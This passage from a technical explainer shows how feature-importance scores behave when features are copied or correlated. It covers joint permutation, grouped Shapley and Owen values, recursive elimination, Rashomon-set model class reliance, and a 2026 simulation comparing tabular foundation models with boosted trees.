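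2 · Var(the group's contribution to the prediction).

In the running example, the model is aX1 + bC + X2 with a + b = 1. The group contributes aX1 + bC, which equals X1 because the columns are identical. Its variance is 1, so the group's score is 2 whatever a and b are, the same as X1's score before we added the copy.

The single reordering is essential. If X1 and C each get their own, their values stop matching and the score becomes 1 + a² + b²:

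| Model | X1 and C shuffled one at a time, scores added | Shuffled together, separate reorderings | Shuffled together, same reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = ½, b = ½ | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a = 3, b = −2 | 26 | 14 | 2 |

Using the same reordering also prevents impossible combinations of values within the group. X1 and C stay equal, so the term k(X1 − C)², which inflated the ordinary score, stays at zero. Joint shuffling can still create impossible combinations between the group and features outside it.

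Gregorutti and colleagues also propose dividing the score by the number of features in the group, so that a small group ranks above a larger one that is equally useful. For copies, this dilutes the score again. X1 and C would score 1 as a group, while X2 would score 2.

Combining features' individual scores cannot replace scoring the group as a whole. According to *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023), the sum favours large groups, the average understates the importance of a group in which only a few features matter, and the maximum reflects only the group's best feature.

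Grouping doesn't fix every problem that correlated features cause in forests. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) simulated three equally important groups and one useless group. The methods it compared ranked the groups correctly when the correlation within each group was the same. When the correlation differed between groups, the important groups with more strongly correlated features scored higher. The forest's trees also used features from the most correlated group most often for their first split, including features in that group that had no effect on the target. Part of the difference in scores may be legitimate, since a sum of features varies more when the features rise and fall together.

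### Refitting without a group

Grouped refitting deletes all the columns of a group, trains a new model and records the rise in error. Deleting X1 and C leaves only X2, so the value falls from 2 to 1 and the group scores 1, the same score X1 had alone. Because each group needs its own model, grouped refitting takes a lot of computation when there are many small groups.

The result also depends heavily on which group the analyst puts redundant columns in. If the analyst groups T with X1, that group scores 1 and X2 scores 0, because X1 and T together determine X2. If T is grouped with X2, X1 scores 0 instead. Putting all three in one group avoids this, but then the score can't distinguish X1 from X2.

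### Groups in Shapley values

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, treat each group of features as one player in a Shapley value. The formula is the usual one with groups in place of features, so it takes far less computation. Putting 50 features into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. They suggest grouping features either by meaning, such as features that describe a house's location, or by statistical dependence. They see no single best way to group features and recommend trying several.

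Adding up the separate Shapley values of a group's features gives the same result as treating the group as one player if the groups are independent and the model adds up their contributions. Otherwise, the results may differ. In the exclusive-or problem with one copy of X1, called C, the separate values of X1 and C sum to ⅓ bit. As one player, the group gets ½ bit, which is the score X1 had before it was copied.

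An analyst who also wants a score for each column can use the *Owen value*. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as dividing the total first among the groups and then among each group's members. In the exclusive-or problem, the group of X1 and C gets ½ bit, or ¼ for each member, and X2 gets ½. Ordinary Shapley values would be 0.17 for X1, 0.17 for C and 0.67 for X2. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) notes that Owen values add up to the total and that they equal Shapley values when every group has one member.

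The Python library SHAP computes Owen values in its partition explainer, which takes a hierarchical clustering of the features as input. According to its documentation, the total for a group of tightly dependent features doesn't depend on how the model behaves when their correlations are broken. The way that total is divided within the group can still depend on this behavior. For linear models, the results equal the standard Shapley values, according to the documentation, so X1 and C would still score 6 and −4 in the earlier example with coefficients of 3 and −2.

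### Removing features one at a time

Recursive elimination, which doesn't require grouping, trains a forest, computes permutation importance, deletes the lowest-scoring feature and repeats with the rest. As it deletes copies, the scores of the remaining copies rise. If the forest uses ten copies of X1 evenly, each scores only 0.02 at first, but the last one left scores 2, the same as X1 without copies.

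Gregorutti and colleagues compared recursive elimination with deleting features in the order of a single initial ranking, using five simulations of 100 runs each. When each method could choose how many features to keep, their errors were similar, but in one design the single ranking kept about 60 features and recursive elimination kept fewer than 20. When both methods kept only five features, recursive elimination was clearly better in three designs with large correlated blocks. Its classification error was 0.115 in the first design and 0.207 in the second, compared with 0.187 and 0.270 for the single ranking. In the third, its squared error was 0.68, compared with 0.78.

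The formula for permutation importance explains the result of the third design. Taken alone, all the relevant features predict the target equally well. They have a correlation of 0.9 within their blocks, but some blocks have five features and others have fifteen. In the ideal model, a feature in a small block scores nearly nine times as much as one in a large block, so the single ranking filled up with features from the small blocks.

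The difference was larger on satellite data, where the task was to classify soil and crops from 36 measurements (four spectral bands at each of nine neighbouring pixels). With five features, the error was 13% for recursive elimination and 48% for the single ranking. One of the four bands never appeared among the single ranking's first ten features in 100 runs. An earlier comparison by Svetnik and colleagues had favoured the single ranking, but it used one real dataset and did not examine correlation.

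Recursive elimination finds a small set of features that predicts well, not the features that affect the target. In another of the five simulations, 800 features formed 20 blocks of 40, and only one feature in each block affected the target. With 100 cases, permutation importance often couldn't distinguish that feature from its neighbours. Both methods had an error of 0.46 with five features, hardly better than guessing.

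### Planting a copy

You can check how an importance score handles copies by adding copies of a feature to the data. Parr and colleagues did this with longitude in their rent data, and Catav and colleagues with a breast cancer gene. *Random Forests* (2008) added noisy copies of two features to simulated data with six relevant features. The six always stayed in the same order, but copies ranked between them. The lowest of the six ranked 16th with five copies of each of the two features and 25th with ten.

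A fuller version of the check has four steps:

1. Choose a high-ranking feature. Fit the model with about ten random seeds and record every feature's score and the test error.
2. Make three new columns: an exact copy, a noisy copy and a shuffled copy, which has the same values in random order. Adding independent noise with 0.23 times the feature's variance gives the noisy copy a correlation of 0.9.
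3. Add one new column at a time and refit with the same seeds and settings. In each run, put the column in a random position and draw a new resample of the training cases. The original fits need the same resamples.
4. Record the score per copy, the group total and the change in the other features. Treat a change as real only if it is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

Checking the result means reordering the columns as well as changing the random seed, because some procedures don't use a seed. A lasso that always selects the first of two identical columns gives the same answer with every seed, and only reordering the columns reveals that its choice is arbitrary.

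The table shows the expected values for each kind of score in the running example. Each score is divided by X1's score before the copy was added, so X1 and X2 both start at 1. The noisy copy has ρ = 0.9.

| Score | Exact copy: X1, C, X2 | Group total | Noisy copy: X1, N, X2 | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of each feature alone | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0.81, 1 | 1.81 |
| Mutual information of each feature alone | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0.77, 1 | 1.77 |
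| Marginal contribution importance (MCI) | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 0.81, 1 | 1.81 |
| LOCO | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0.19, 0, 1 | 0.19 |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.595, 0.405, 1 | 1 |
| Impurity importance, random splits | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.595, 0.405, 1 | 1 |
| Impurity importance, best splits | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Permutation, model uses copies equally | 0.25, 0.25, 1 | 0.5 | – | – |
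| Permutation, model uses only X1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Marginal SHAP, model uses copies equally | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Marginal SHAP, model uses only X1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.63, 0.45, 1 | 1.08 |
| Joint shuffling, grouped refitting or one Shapley player | group 1, X2 1 | 1 | group 1, X2 1 | 1 |

The SHAP rows use average absolute scores, and the impurity importance rows are for trees that break ties at random. Dashes mark cases where the ideal model would not use N.

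The shuffled copy should score 0 in every row and leave the other scores unchanged. A score above 0 shows how much importance is being assigned to noise. If the other scores change, adding a column was enough to affect the model. In forests, this can happen because the extra column changes which features compete for each split. *Understanding Random Forests* points out that extra copies can also raise or lower a forest's accuracy, depending on the feature, so the record should include the test error.

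Real data will not match the table exactly because features may overlap or interact. If the Shapley group total rises when the copy is added, this suggests the copied feature adds more value alone than alongside other features, while a fall suggests the opposite. If X1 and C swap ranks between runs, the analyst should ignore their order and report their average or group score.

### Equally accurate models

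Retraining shows only the models that one procedure produces. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) consider the *Rashomon set*, which is every model of a chosen type whose error is within a small margin ε of a reference model's. *Model class reliance* is the range from a feature's lowest to its highest permutation importance across the set. They usually define importance as the error after shuffling the feature divided by the error before, but the difference between the two works similarly.

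A high lower end means every good model relies heavily on the feature. A low upper end means no good model relies on it much, so the analyst can drop it with little loss in performance. When C is an exact copy of X1 and the model is linear with no negative coefficients, the difference ranges from 0 to 2 for each of X1 and C, even with ε = 0. The difference is exactly 2 for X2, and also for X1 and C shuffled together.

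Suppose the noisy copy N has ρ = 0.9, ε is 0.05 (a tenth of the noise variance), and the coefficients can take any values. The importance of X1 then ranges from about 0.55 to 4.35, but the importance of X1 and N as a pair ranges only from about 1.55 to 2.45. The range for X2 is about the same as for the pair. If grouping two features narrows the range, that is a sign that they can replace each other.

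Fisher and colleagues used the method to study COMPAS, a proprietary model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the model, so they calculated how much any model that closely predicts its scores could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and features that might stand in for them were probably not the main factors in COMPAS's scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of their models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

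Finding the two ends of the range is hard for flexible models. In *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, Smith, Mansilla and Goulding start from a fitted forest and use surrogate splits, which divide the cases identically using a different feature. To find the upper end for X1, they replace splits on other features with surrogate splits on X1, then exchange trees for others that make the same predictions but rely more on X1. Reversing both steps gives the lower end. If X1 has an exact copy, each is a perfect surrogate for the other, so X1 can take over all of the copy's splits or give up all of its own.

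Other summaries keep more detail than the lowest and highest importance values. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists point clouds and full distributions of importance as options. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) plots these point clouds for near-optimal models of several types at once. Including several types matters because trees and linear models can divide credit among copies differently.

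### A simulation with known importances

In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested how well different models recover true importances. They focused mainly on *tabular foundation models*, which are pretrained neural networks that take a table's labelled cases as input and predict new cases without further training. They compared two of these, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and the elastic net, a linear regression that combines the lasso and ridge penalties.

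Their simulated tables had 10 or 50 features and 200 or 1,000 training cases. In each table, 60% of the features were useless. Some of the others came in pairs with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The target depends on the average of the two features in a *redundant pair*, and on only one of them in a *proxy pair*. The target was linear, had a threshold, was curved in several ways, or consisted only of products of features. This gave 48 scenarios, each run 50 times.

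At a correlation of 0.9 and with a linear target, each member of a redundant pair has a marginal importance of 0.90, a Shapley importance of 0.475 and a conditional importance of only 0.05. A proxy pair has the same true scores as X1 and N. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimated marginal importance by fitting a model to each feature alone, conditional importance by LOCO and Shapley importance by SAGE. They used SAGE only for tables with 10 features because of its cost. The table gives the average rank correlation between estimated and true importances, leaving out the useless features:

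| Importance and target | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, linear | 0.827 | 0.812 | 0.711 to 0.775 | 0.836 |
| Marginal, curved | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809 to 0.868 | −0.028 |
| Conditional, linear | 0.922 | 0.927 | 0.881 to 0.899 | 0.931 |
| Conditional, curved | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743 to 0.779 | 0.210 |
| Conditional, products | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.651 to 0.710 | −0.079 |
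| Shapley, curved | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 | −0.039 |

The foundation models did better than boosted trees on marginal and conditional importance and about equally well on Shapley importance. The elastic net was as good as any model when the target was linear, but nearly useless when the target was curved or made of products. Some of the correlations are low partly because features with equal true importance almost never get equal estimates.

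The advantage on marginal importance may come partly from the test's design. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned the boosted trees once on all the features and reused the settings for models with a single feature, which can make those models overfit. When the target consisted only of products, every true marginal importance was 0, but the absolute values of the estimates added up to between 1.7 and 6.5 times the target's variance for boosted trees, compared with 0.07 for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 for TabICLv2.

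The clearest exception came with strong correlation. One test used 1,000 cases, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and a target made of products. The task was to pick out the features with non-zero conditional importance, given how many there were. Boosted trees found about 75% of them on average, TabPFN-3 67% and TabICLv2 57%. But averaged over all the scenarios with targets made of products, both foundation models predicted more accurately than any of the boosted trees, so better predictions don't guarantee a better choice among correlated features.

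Most of the published results are averages over the three correlation levels, so they show little about how recovery changes as features become near-copies. The simulation also had no exact copies, and SAGE used the features' true distribution, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.
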